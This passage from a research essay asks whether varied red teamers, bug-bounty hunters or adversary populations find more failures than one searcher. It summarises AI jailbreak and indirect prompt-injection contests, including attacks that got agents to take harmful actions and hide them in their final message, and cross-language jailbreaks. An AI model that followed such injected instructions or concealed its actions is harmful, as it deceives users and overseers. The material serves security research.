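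Some of Microsoft's findings depended on skills that a specialist in chatbots might lack. In one product that processed video, the team found an outdated software component, unrelated to the language model, through which an attacker could reach internal systems. In another operation, the testers obtained private data by combining a weakness in a less common language with hidden instructions and code execution. Specialists confined to language, prompt injection and conventional security might each have found one step and considered it minor. A generalist could connect the steps, and so could specialists who talk to one another.

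Microsoft's experience gives less support for hiring a specialist for every language. Its team tested the Phi-3.5 models in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The developers had done the later stages of training only in English, but the models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages, so a Spanish-speaking tester would find many of the same failures as an English-speaking one. Bullwinkel and colleagues caution that this may not hold for languages with less training data, or for cultures with different ideas of what is harmful.

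### What testers' backgrounds leave out

Two interview studies help explain how teams come to overlook failures. They describe the choices that experiments usually hold fixed, but do not measure how many failures teams miss.

In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attack prompts. Twenty thought of red teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, and judged their work by its success rate, coverage and variety. The other two thought of it as detecting bad content. They used categories of harm fixed beforehand and measured success against labelled examples.

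Alvarado Garcia and colleagues attribute this split to the interviewees' training, with the first view coming from reinforcement learning and the second from language processing. Their own figures make that doubtful. Only four of the 22 interviewees described their field as machine learning or reinforcement learning, while 14 named language models or language processing, so most people with a language background must have held the first view. Both people who thought of the task as detecting content studied longer conversations, but only one of the 20 who thought of it as search did. The other 19 looked only at single prompts and answers. Because one group had only two people, this is at most a hint that a tester's idea of the task affects which failures she can find.

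All 22 had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from other fields on red teaming. Several felt this was a gap. One said that judging instructions for making poison gas requires a professional. Another, working abroad, wasn't sure whether to count advice about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law there differed from his own country's. A third had seen a model answer the same question about phones and eyesight with a harsh warning in English and casual reassurance in Chinese, a difference that only someone who reads both languages would have noticed.

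Without other expertise, people relied on their own judgement. One interviewee concentrated on illegal activities because they seemed more serious than fake news about celebrities. Another interviewee's team collected social stigmas to test a model on, and kept the ones that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the US.

Such choices spread because ten of the 22 reused other people's collections and usually accepted the categories that came with them. Even if several teams are hired to reduce overlap, those that start from the same collection will tend to miss the same failures, however different their members are. Reuse can also make a search look more varied than it is. One interviewee found that a popular collection of more than 100 harmful actions consisted mostly of the same few, reworded.

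### How employers blunt the search

*Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who test generative AI or manage such work, in companies, universities and government projects. Eleven described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. A serious finding at that point delays the release. One interviewee's boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the blue team, the defenders, win. Another interviewee's team found that it could shut off the sensors feeding a weather-prediction system. The defenders could not fix this, and managers ordered the attacks to stop.

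The red teams were often junior and outnumbered. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. If such a team reports few failures, the cause may be its junior, outnumbered position rather than its methods, so comparing teams from different organisations by their reports could be misleading.

Some of the companies assigned people separate areas, but in a way that hardly tests whether this helps. At a social media company, four people each monitored a different list of banned keywords, and their discussions didn't go beyond the lists. An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of four or five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Assigning areas by word list leaves little overlap and makes coverage easy to report, but nobody is assigned to look for harmful answers that use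 none of the listed words.

Testers who know a model well can also search more narrowly. One interviewee said that testers who work closely with developers look for the bugs they would expect from the way the model was trained, and become less creative. Some organisations try to correct for this. A manager told testers to ignore attacks already described online, assuming engineers had fixed them, but this would work only if they had. One company recruited unusually aggressive users to work alongside its professional testers. Ren and colleagues don't report whether either measure uncovered more failures.

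Hiring a domain expert didn't always solve the problem either. Psychologists advised one company on a therapy chatbot and helped test it, but they didn't know how generative AI works. Their standard questionnaires were sound in a clinic, but users found them confusing or unsatisfying when a chatbot asked the questions, so the company shortened them. As in Nielsen's telephone-banking study, the work required people with both kinds of expertise, in this case therapy and how people talk to an AI.

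People may become specialists for reasons that have little to do with their skill at finding failures. At one company, the people who checked AI-generated pornography were at first mostly men. Some found the work distressing and left or moved to other tasks, and managers gradually gave it to women, whom they considered less likely to quit.

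## What do bug-bounty programmes show?

A bug bounty divides the search for flaws among hunters without a manager assigning areas. It usually pays only for the first report of a flaw, so hunters do best where they are better than their rivals or where few rivals are looking.

Suppose the online shop pays $1,000 to the first hunter who reports a flaw, and ten hunters each have an 80% chance of finding a particular refund flaw. At least one of them will almost certainly find it, but each has only about a 10% chance of being first, so each can expect about $100 from looking for it. If one of them knows a little Polish and has a 20% chance of finding a flaw that appears only in that language, she can expect $200 from looking for that flaw instead, provided nobody else does.

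The rewards don't always lead hunters to search where the shop needs them. If the hunter who speaks poor Polish had a 5% chance of finding the Polish flaw, searching for it would be worth only $50 to her, and she would keep looking for the refund flaw. But the other nine hunters would almost certainly find that flaw without her, so the shop would gain more if she searched in Polish. A manager could assign her to do so, while a bounty programme would have to offer a larger reward for Polish flaws to get her to switch.

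A bounty crowd differs from a single employee in how many people search, how they are paid, who chooses to take part and how varied their skills are. Most of the evidence comes from records of what hunters reported, which seldom separate the effects of these differences.

### What one hunter can expect to find

In *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) studied how hunters respond to these incentives on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many companies. They collected the dates and sizes of rewards from 35 public programmes between December 2013 and February 2016.

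Programmes with more hunters had more rewarded bugs, and slightly more per hunter. The number of rewarded bugs was roughly proportional to h^1.10, where h is the number of hunters, so a programme with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many. Programmes seldom pay for duplicates, so the number of rewarded bugs is close to a count of distinct failures.

Individual hunters rarely found many bugs in any one programme. Among the more productive ones, the share who found more than x bugs fell as 1/x^1.63, so only about a third as many hunters found more than 20 bugs as found more than ten. Maillart and colleagues conclude that the average number of bugs a hunter can expect to find in a programme is bounded, though a few people find far more. If the formula held for all hunters, the most productive fifth would find a little over half of the bugs. The paper gives inconsistent cut-offs for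 this pattern, about 40 bugs per hunter in the text and about 400 in a caption.

To explain why hunters stop, Maillart and colleagues weigh the falling chance of finding another bug against the growing reward. They write the expected payoff of reaching the kth bug as:

Uₖ = Pₖ × Rₖ

Pₖ is the chance of getting that far, and Rₖ is the total reward for doing so. The researchers then fitted a curve to each.

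| Where the hunter searches | Chance of reaching bug k | Total reward by then | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One programme | k^−1.85 | k^1.40 | k^−0.45 |
| All 35 programmes | k^−1.05 | k^1.24 | k^0.19 |

Within one programme, a hunter's expected payoff at the tenth bug is about 35% of the payoff at the first. Across all programmes, the expected payoff at the tenth bug is about 55% higher than at the first. Hunters therefore have good reason to move to other programmes as they keep searching.

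It is hard to tell from the same figures what limits the number of bugs a hunter finds. A hunter who stops after three may have run out of ideas or left for a programme that pays better. Maillart and colleagues had no data on the time hunters spent, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

They favour the explanation that hunters vary in skills and mindset. Following a 1999 theory by Brady, Anderson and Ball, they argue that each hunter therefore puts the software in a slightly different environment, which can bring out bugs that others would miss. This could well be true, but there are simpler reasons for more hunters to go with more bugs. A large product with many bugs will attract more hunters. A large crowd is also more likely to include one of the rare people who find dozens of bugs, which might explain why the number of bugs grew slightly faster than the number of hunters.

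Maillart and colleagues also use the theory to criticise Uber for designing its 2016 bounty as a way to find people to hire. They think this treats hunters as interchangeable, when a company benefits from having many different ones. But the reward data also fit another explanation, that hunters stop early because other programmes pay better. If that is the reason, a salaried employee would have less reason to stop.

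### The rush to new programmes

Most programmes received the majority of their bugs within weeks of opening. After that, the typical rate fell with a programme's age t roughly as t^−0.40, so a programme ten times as old received bugs at about 40% of the rate. Exceptions included Twitter's programme, where the rate was almost constant, and that of the Russian social network VKontakte, where it peaked months after the programme opened.

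A falling rate of bug reports usually suggests that few easy bugs remain, but on a bounty platform it can also mean that hunters have moved to other programmes. Maillart and colleagues tested this by relating the number of reports each programme received per month to the number of new programmes launched that month, controlling for the programme's popularity, average reward and age. In the simplest version of their analysis, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month for each existing programme.

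Newer programmes lost the most reports when another programme launched, although the researchers had expected older ones to. In the regression that compares each programme only with itself over time, a launch reduces a brand-new programme's reports by about 1.2 a month, and the loss shrinks with age until it disappears at about 16 months. This may be because the regression measures changes in the number of reports instead of percentage changes, and an old programme has fewer reports to lose.

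Specialisation could be another reason. Maillart and colleagues describe two kinds of specialist among bounty hunters. Some know one company's products very well and would lose that advantage if they moved. Others know one type of flaw and can look for it in many companies' products, so a new programme gives them more places to look. If the second group leaves early and the first stays, an old programme would have fewer hunters left who are likely to move. Maillart and colleagues don't test this, and their data don't show how many hunters belong to each group.

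A hunter who has tested refund systems at 20 other companies may find the shop's common refund flaws in a week and move on. Someone who has studied the shop's agent for a year is more likely to find the trick that combines refunds with Polish. The bounty can attract both without anyone deciding how to divide the work, but the shop can't make either stay.

### How often do hunters find the same bug?

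*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) examined overlap directly, using reports about two web browsers, Chromium (the open-source project behind most of Google Chrome's code) and Mozilla's Firefox. Both projects record duplicate reports as well as original ones.

| | Chromium, 2008–2022 | Firefox, 2012–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 25,358 | 6,066 |
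| Reports from outsiders | 48% | 30% |
| Duplicate reports | 15% | 21% |
| Flaws in stable releases found again | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Flaws in development releases found again | 4.3% | 12.4% |

Most people use stable releases, while testers and hunters try out development releases. Atefi and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered only if a different person reported it. Their rediscovery rates are mostly higher than those in an earlier study by Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, who used a much smaller sample and estimated about 4.6% for Chromium and a similar rate for Firefox.

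These low rates may understate how often two hunters given the same time would find the same flaws, because nobody can find a flaw again in the current version once developers have fixed it. Chromium's developers took an average of 12 days to fix flaws in development releases and 81 days to fix those in stable releases, so a second hunter had much longer to find a flaw in a stable release. Stable releases also attracted 1,297 outside reporters, against 198 for development releases. After allowing for these differences, Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws are easier to find in development releases.

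Many rediscoveries came within a few days of the first report. The chance of rediscovery then fell quickly and stayed low for a long time. This pattern suggests a small set of flaws that many people can find and a larger set that can stay hidden for years. This difference in difficulty limits what a second search can add.

Rewards may increase the overlap in what hunters find. Hunters rediscovered critical flaws in Chromium more often than less severe ones, and both projects pay more for severe flaws. They also rediscovered low-severity flaws more often than moderate ones, possibly because those are easy to find. The refund flaw in the shop example could attract ten hunters because it pays well or because it is easy to find.

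### Do outsiders find different bugs?

A company gains little from a bounty if the hunters find only what its own staff would have found, so Atefi and colleagues compared outsiders' reports with those from internal teams. In Chromium, internal teams most often found errors in which the browser reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a task (32.5% of their finds). Outsiders more often reported errors in which the browser uses memory it has already released. In Firefox, the internal team most often reported flaws in the part that speeds up JavaScript, while outsiders most often reported flaws in the part that represents the contents of a web page.

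Atefi and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the two groups' reports in all five properties they tested: severity, type of weakness, affected component, programming language and release. But with thousands of reports, even quite small differences will be statistically significant. Both groups' Chromium reports most often involved the same component, and memory-bounds errors were the most common type of weakness in both groups' Firefox reports.

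Some of the contrast arises because the two groups tended to examine different versions of Chromium. Stable releases accounted for 79% of outsiders' reports and 50% of internal ones. But the groups still differed in the other four properties when Atefi and colleagues compared only reports about stable releases, so access to different versions can't explain all of it. Employees and outsiders also differ in pay, tools and knowledge of the code, and the study doesn't separate the effects of these differences. It shows that the two groups complement each other, which is useful to a browser maker, but it doesn't show that they do so because the outsiders are varied.

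Outsiders also don't necessarily look where criminals do. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. All 37 Chromium flaws affected stable releases. In Firefox, the component with the most exploited flaws was one that outsiders seldom reported on. With so few exploited flaws, these patterns are tentative, but they give companies a reason to adjust their rewards instead of assuming that outsiders will find the most dangerous flaws unprompted.

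### Is a crowd cheaper than an employee?

The founder of curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps 30 billion installations, writes on the blog that carries *The pressure* that curl's bug bounty ran from April 2019 to January 2026 and paid a little over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. That comes to roughly $1,150 per vulnerability and about $15,000 a year, a small fraction of the cost of a full-time security engineer.

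This sum leaves out most of the work. Hunters who searched for weeks and found nothing were not paid, nor was anyone who found a flaw second. The maintainers also had to check every report. In earlier years, a little over 15% of reports were real vulnerabilities, so the maintainers read six or seven reports for each one. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so they read more than 20. A company that compares what each approach finds for the same amount of its own money will therefore tend to favour the crowd, but a comparison based on the same total hours could give a different result.

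### Contests to break AI models

Large public contests have applied the same approach to AI agents, usually with different rules about repeats. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest that Gray Swan held in spring 2025, in which entrants tried to make agents break their own policies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which entrants had to use an indirect prompt injection to make an agent take a harmful action, and usually also had to keep the agent's final message from revealing what had happened.

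| | Agent contest | Prompt-injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Entrants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models attacked | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attempts per success | about 29 | about 31 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

The prizes came to about 10 cents per attempt in the first contest and 15 cents in the second, so entrants did most of the work for very little money.

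Neither total is a count of distinct failures. The first contest gave prizes for the number of successes and for speed, as well as for being first to break a model. An entrant with a working method had good reason to try it on every other model and scenario, whereas a bounty hunter would usually earn nothing by reporting the same flaw again. Gray Swan's researchers found groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least five scenarios and on at least two models. One fill-in-the-blank attack worked in 58% of the scenarios on one model and in 33% to 50% on four others.

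The second contest had the same problem. Dziemian and colleagues removed duplicates only when two attacks on the same model and scenario matched exactly, so changing a single character made an attack count as new. They also found general strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios. The 8,648 successes may therefore come from far fewer weaknesses.

For all 13 models, successes rose in nearly direct proportion to attempts, with no sign of the slowdown in Maillart and colleagues' data. A browser maker fixes a bug once somebody reports it, and pays for it only once. If a model stays the same throughout a contest, entrants can keep exploiting one weakness until the contest ends, which helps to explain the difference. Successes can therefore keep rising steadily even if entrants stopped finding new kinds of failure in the first week.

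The contests also provide little evidence on whether more attackers would help. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's attack success rate and the number of people who attacked it. But most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, too narrow a range to reveal much, and a larger crowd can find more kinds of failure without changing the success rate.

Dziemian and colleagues report that a few skilled entrants had a disproportionate influence on the results. Similarly, about 50 workers made most of the attacks in Anthropic's 2022 exercise. An organiser who could identify such people beforehand might get most of the successes by hiring them, and an open contest has the benefit of identifying them.

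Comparing entrants' skill is hard, however, because they chose their own targets. In the first contest, hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct requests in 5.7%. A person who tried only hidden instructions could look nearly five times as skilled as an equally able person who tried only direct requests.

### A contest that pays for broader flaws

The organisers of the 2024 generative AI contest at DEF CON asked for broader failures. A CSET researcher who won the prize for best single submission recalls first succeeding with a conventional jailbreak, which got a small open model to describe a biological attack, partly by switching between languages. That earned a reward, but on the second day the organisers added a higher reward tier for substantial flaws, which contestants had to demonstrate with hundreds of samples.

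The winner then looked for a type of use for which the model was unsuitable, and chose legal advice. The judges decided that eight prompts that reliably produced false legal information were not enough, and asked for 20. DEF CON treated the 20 prompts as evidence of one flaw, whereas the 2025 agent contest might have counted them as 20 successes. The organisers responded to the flaw by adding a warning to the model's documentation. A contest with DEF CON's rule will produce fewer reports, but each should describe a broader flaw.

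The winning entry also shows how a generalist can sometimes do without a specialist's knowledge. The researcher first tried to get the model to agree with common legal misconceptions, which meant reading every answer closely. The researcher then asked about laws that did not exist, and these answers were much easier to judge because any confident summary had to be false. The researcher still concluded that testing legal advice properly would take a panel of lawyers, since they know best which mistakes would cause harm.

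Judges' skills can narrow a search too. After struggling to assess answers in Japanese and Korean, the organisers required all submissions to be in English. Contestants then had no reason to look for failures in other languages, even if many of them spoke one. If the shop's staff can't read Polish, offering more money for Polish failures won't help until the shop finds someone who can check them.

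Contests like these have become routine. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest up to August 2026 and a separate three-week bounty on agents as companies deploy them. The bounty should come closer to the conditions in which ordinary users and criminals encounter an agent.

### When hunters share the same AI tools

In 2026, AI tools made it easy for almost anyone to submit a convincing bug report. Bugcrowd, a bounty platform whose clients include OpenAI, received more than four times its usual number of submissions during three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Most were false alarms or poor work. In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws through its open-source bounty. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*,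 quotes the company as saying the vast majority of automated submissions were invalid.

At curl, the quality of reports later recovered. The project stopped paying rewards at the end of January and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and the number of reports fell sharply. In March it returned to HackerOne, still without rewards. By late April, as its founder writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and 15–16% were real vulnerabilities. Less than 5% had been real in 2025, so the project was confirming at least six times as many vulnerabilities per month as it had that year.

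Cash rewards were evidently not necessary to attract good reports, at least for a program as widely used as curl, although the tools improved and the reporting site changed during the same months. Recognition may be enough for some hunters. An unpaid scheme might work less well for the shop, because few people build a reputation by breaking one retailer's customer-service agent.

Shared tools also make hunters more alike in what they find. In the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, developers ask anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as already public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs at once, often on the same day. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, complained of "enormous duplication" from people using the same tools. Curl's founder has also noticed very detailed duplicate reports.

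These are maintainers' impressions rather than measured rates, but they bear on the value of variety. The number of hunters grew while their methods became more similar, and several people began reporting the same bugs at once. People who use the same AI model may search more like copies of one person than like different hunters.

Curl's experience suggests that searches can differ even when they all use AI. Anthropic's Mythos model found one minor vulnerability in its first scan of the code. Soon afterwards, the project confirmed twelve vulnerabilities in about half a release cycle, at a time when almost all reporters seemed to be using AI. Together, the reporters surely spent far more time than one scan took, and they used various tools, so this isn't a fair comparison of one searcher with many. But it shows that a single pass by a very capable model can leave much for others to find.

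### Newcomers or proven hunters?

Some companies have responded by relying less on an open crowd. GitHub (2026) now has an invitation-only group for hunters with at least one critical finding or a set number of lesser ones. It pays them $30,000 or more for a critical flaw and $1,000 for a minor one, compared with $10,000 and $250 in the public programme. Hunters without an established record can submit up to four reports to prove themselves. A newcomer whose reports each had a 15% chance of being valid would have about a 48% chance of getting at least one accepted in four reports.

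In 2018, Maillart and colleagues recommended that companies spend their effort on recruiting new people instead of retaining those who had already done well, because new people bring new skills. That advice works best when bad reports take little time to check. Suppose a company has 40 hours for checking and each report takes two. It can read 20 reports, which will contain three real flaws if 15% are valid but only one if 5% are. Recruiting another hundred hunters won't help if nobody has time to read their reports.

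The best mix of newcomers and trusted hunters depends on how much time a programme has to check reports. A programme with plenty of time can accept newcomers, some of whom will look where its regular hunters don't. One with little time needs people whose reports it can trust, though it may miss a specialist in one type of flaw who would have found a single unusual bug and moved on.

Companies can also keep their programmes open to everyone and change the rewards. In 2026 Google raised its rewards for Android, lowered those for Chrome, and said that AI had made it much easier to find variants of known problems, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. The closest a bounty programme comes to assigning hunters to new areas is paying more for problems that few people can find and less for those that many now can.

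To find out how much variety itself contributes, the shop could recruit eight people of similar proven skill, four who work in much the same way and four who work differently from one another. It could give each person ten hours and the same AI tools, and pay by the hour to remove the race to be first. If the two groups consistently differed in the distinct flaws they found over repeated trials, that would be good evidence about the effect of variety. Neither the bounty records nor the contests include such a comparison.

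## Is one adversary enough in reinforcement learning?

Researchers can test the effect of adding searchers more cleanly with programs than with bounty hunters. They can create several adversaries with the same design, divide a fixed number of training steps among them, and repeat the experiment from different random starting points. But most such experiments measure how robust the defender becomes and don't count the distinct failures the adversaries find.

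### A robot and its adversary

A robot that learns to walk in a simulator may fall over on a real floor because the simulator's values for friction or mass are slightly wrong. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) treat such errors as unexpected forces pushing on the robot. They train a second program, the adversary, to apply the forces that disrupt the robot most. At each moment, the robot's program and the adversary both observe the robot's state and choose an action. If the robot receives a reward of r, the adversary receives −r.

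The robot and the adversary take turns learning, and each is held fixed while the other practises against it. If the adversary never changed, the robot could learn to cope only with that adversary's pushes. The strength of the pushes also matters, because a robot learns nothing from an adversary that can always knock it over.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each of five simulated tasks. On four of them, training with an adversary led to higher average rewards than training without one, even when nothing disturbed the robot after training. The fifth task, balancing a pole on a cart, was easy with or without an adversary.

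Engineers still use this method with a single adversary, as in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025). But the training can be unstable. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that it may fail to converge even on simple problems. One cause, according to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), is that the adversary can learn faster than the robot and push too hard. The paper proposes keeping one adversary but measuring the harm it does relative to the force it uses, so that it is no longer rewarded for force alone.

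### Learning to lean into the wind

A robot trained against a single adversary can also learn habits that fail in other conditions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot learning to walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It then falls over when the wind changes direction, and may fall even when the wind stops.

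The table gives made-up numbers for this example. The robot can lean one way or the other, or brace with a wide, slow stance. It has no information about the wind's direction beforehand.

| Robot's policy | Metres walked, north wind | Metres walked, south wind | Average if each is equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean north | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Lean south | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Brace | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Bracing is the safest policy, but the robot may never learn it by taking turns with one adversary. The robot does best against a north wind by leaning north. The adversary's best response, the policy that does the most damage to the robot in its current state, is then a south wind. The robot learns to lean south, the adversary switches back to a north wind, and the cycle can continue forever.

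An adversary that chooses its policy at random, known as a mixed strategy, would break the cycle. If it tosses a coin to pick a direction before each walk, leaning averages 5 metres and bracing averages 7, so the robot learns to brace. The two sides are then in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own strategy.

Standard adversaries can't do this. Many include some randomness, but they draw each push separately from a bell curve. If the curve is narrow, the robot leans against the average push. If it is wide, the pushes tend to cancel out over a walk, and the robot never faces a strong, steady wind from an unknown side.

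### Responding to a growing pool

One way to obtain a mixed strategy is to keep old opponents instead of discarding them. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, call their version of this policy-space response oracles. It repeats four steps:

1. Play every policy in one side's pool against every policy in the other's, and record the average rewards in a table.
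2. Use the table to work out how often each side should use each of its policies.
3. Train a new policy for each side against opponents drawn from the other side's mixture. (The "oracle" is this training run, which finds an approximate best response.)
4. Add the new policies to the pools.

Suppose the pools start with a robot that leans north and a wind from the north. Training first adds a wind from the south and then a robot that leans south. Each side's best mixture of its two policies is then half and half. The robot's best response to that mixture is to brace, and once training adds a robot that braces, neither side can gain from a new policy.

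The choice of mixture in the second step makes a large difference. If each side responds only to its opponent's latest policy, the two sides go back to cycling through strategies. Responding to the equilibrium mixture avoids this, but the new policy may play poorly in situations that the mixture never leads to. Lanctot and colleagues therefore give every policy in the pool at least a small chance of being used.

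The pool may have to become very large. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium uses all three moves equally, so the method can't find it until the pool contains every move. Many games need only a small share of their strategies, but in the worst case the time required grows exponentially.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023) applied this method to five simulated robots in *Game-Theoretic Robust Reinforcement Learning Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*. They also limited how much a disturbance could change from one moment to the next, which made it more like real wind. Under these steadier pushes, a robot trained with an earlier robustness method tended to fall to one side, while theirs kept its balance better. However, they changed both the pool of opponents and the kind of disturbance used in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of the pool.

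### One, three or five adversaries

Vinitsky and colleagues use a simpler method that needs no table of results. They start with several adversaries whose neural networks have different random weights. Before each episode, the program picks one adversary at random, with equal chances, to disturb the robot throughout the episode. The adversary does this by adding up to a quarter of the robot's maximum command to each motor. The robot learns from every episode, but each adversary learns only from its own.

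These adversaries have the same design and goal, and differ only because of their random starting weights and the random noise in their training. For the online shop, this would be like replacing one generalist with several copies of her who share her hours. Vinitsky and colleagues expect the adversaries to become different because the robot keeps changing. Once it learns to resist one adversary, another can get more reward by pushing in a different way. They would expect all the adversaries to end up the same if the robot had only one weakness.

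The experiments used three simulated robots (the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Half-Cheetah and the four-legged Ant) and ten random seeds for each arrangement. Every arrangement had the same total number of simulated steps, so when there were three adversaries, each got about a third as much practice as a single adversary would have.

Vinitsky and colleagues swapped adversaries between runs to see whether the robots had learned to resist only familiar opponents. Robots trained with one adversary did well against it but very badly against the adversary from any other run. Robots trained with three did well against nearly all of them. The adversaries trained in threes might simply have been weaker, because each had less practice. The scores also average over the three adversaries from each run, which could hide a dangerous one.

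A second test avoids this problem by using no adversaries. The robots had to move with unfamiliar combinations of friction on different parts of their bodies. The table gives the average reward over eight such tests. The last column shows domain randomisation, in which a designer chooses what to vary during training, here mass and friction.

| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomisation |
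|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-Cheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The Hopper earned 75% more reward with three adversaries than with one. The Half-Cheetah earned 13% more with five adversaries than with one, while the Ant earned 2% more with three and no more with five. Vinitsky and colleagues conclude that a population improved robustness on all three robots, but for the Ant that conclusion depends on choosing the better of two population sizes after seeing the results. They also give no standard deviations for these averages, so the 2% could easily be chance.

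The total number of steps was constant, so extra steps can't explain the Hopper's improvement. This makes the experiment unusually good evidence that several searchers can be better than one even when none of them is a specialist.

The Hopper's reward rose with the number of adversaries up to three, then tended to fall as the number increased to eleven. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each member of a large population gets too little practice to be a useful opponent, but they didn't test this directly.

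Domain randomisation did best on two robots and worst on the third, the Half-Cheetah. It had an advantage, because the tests used friction values from the ends of its training range. But the Half-Cheetah learned to do well at low friction, which made it worse at everything else. When Vinitsky and colleagues changed the friction range, domain randomisation did best on that robot too. A designer who knows where the failures are can thus do better than a population of adversaries, but a poor choice of what to vary can leave the robot worse off than with no protection.

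### Could one better adversary do as well?

A population of adversaries doesn't change which robot is best. In the wind example, bracing has the best worst case however many adversaries there are. Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, prove this in general. If R(φ) is the robot's reward against adversary φ, then for any given robot:

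lowest possible R(φ) = lowest possible value of min(R(φ₁), …, R(φₘ))

The strongest of m adversaries can do no more damage than a single ideal one. The same limit applies to the average that Vinitsky and colleagues use, because m ideal adversaries would each do the maximum damage. Any benefit from adding adversaries must therefore come from the training process, which can get stuck on a weak attack or cycle without converging.

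Having more adversaries makes it less likely that all of them are weak. Suppose one in 20 randomly chosen adversaries comes close to doing the worst possible damage. The chance that a random set of m adversaries includes none of these is 0.95^m, so a set of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Dong and colleagues prove a bound of this form, though in practice they train their adversaries instead of drawing them at random.

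Vinitsky and colleagues leave open which of these problems their population solved. The population may have acted as a mixed strategy, or it may have raised the chance that at least one adversary was strong. If the first explanation is right, a single adversary that could randomise might do as well, for example by receiving a random number along with its observations of the robot. They suggest this experiment but don't report trying it.

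Where an adversary pushes could also matter. Pinto and colleagues hand-picked the points where their adversary pushed, such as the Hopper's foot or both feet of a two-legged walker, and got good results from one adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues found that one adversary slightly lowered the Hopper's reward on their validation tests, which varied its overall mass and friction. They suggest that the hand-picked points may explain the difference. If so, an engineer's knowledge of a robot's weak spots can make up for having only one adversary.

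Dong and colleagues also used hand-picked points, but their results cast doubt on that explanation. They trained new adversaries against each finished robot. The table gives the robots' rewards against these new adversaries (higher is better).

| Robot | No adversary in training | One | Population, equal weight | Population, weakest members ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
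| Half-Cheetah | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.68 |

One adversary helped the Hopper but made almost no difference to the other two robots. On the two-legged Walker2d, an equally weighted population was no better than one adversary. The population also cut the robot's reward from 0.84 to 0.43 when nothing disturbed the robot.

The last column shows results for Dong and colleagues' own method. In each round, the method ranks the adversaries by how much damage they do, and both the robot's training and the adversaries' updates use only the most damaging ones. They argue that giving every adversary equal weight makes the robot's training focus less on the worst cases. This fits the Hopper's worse results with more than three adversaries, since poorly trained adversaries would take up a growing share of its practice. But the results varied a lot between runs,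 and ranking the adversaries takes extra simulated episodes, so the selection rule isn't the only possible reason for the improvement.

Other methods use a population in different ways. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, describes pools that include saved earlier versions of an adversary, and methods that run many episodes and train the defender only on the ones where the defender did worst. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, select attackers for the damage they do and for how differently they behave. Unlike league training with its exploiters, none of these methods gives the adversaries separate roles.

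*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these approaches in small battles from the computer game StarCraft II. The defenders are teams of units that must cooperate, and an attacker can briefly make some units take harmful actions. The paper's own attack disrupts one randomly chosen unit and then the teammates that react most strongly to help it. The table gives the defending teams' average win rates over six maps, with five seeds each.

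| Attacks during training | No attack | Random attack | Attack by a varied population | Lee and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| Random | 99.3% | 89.4% | 76.9% | 63.5% |
| One adversary | 92.5% | 78.0% | 77.9% | 52.5% |
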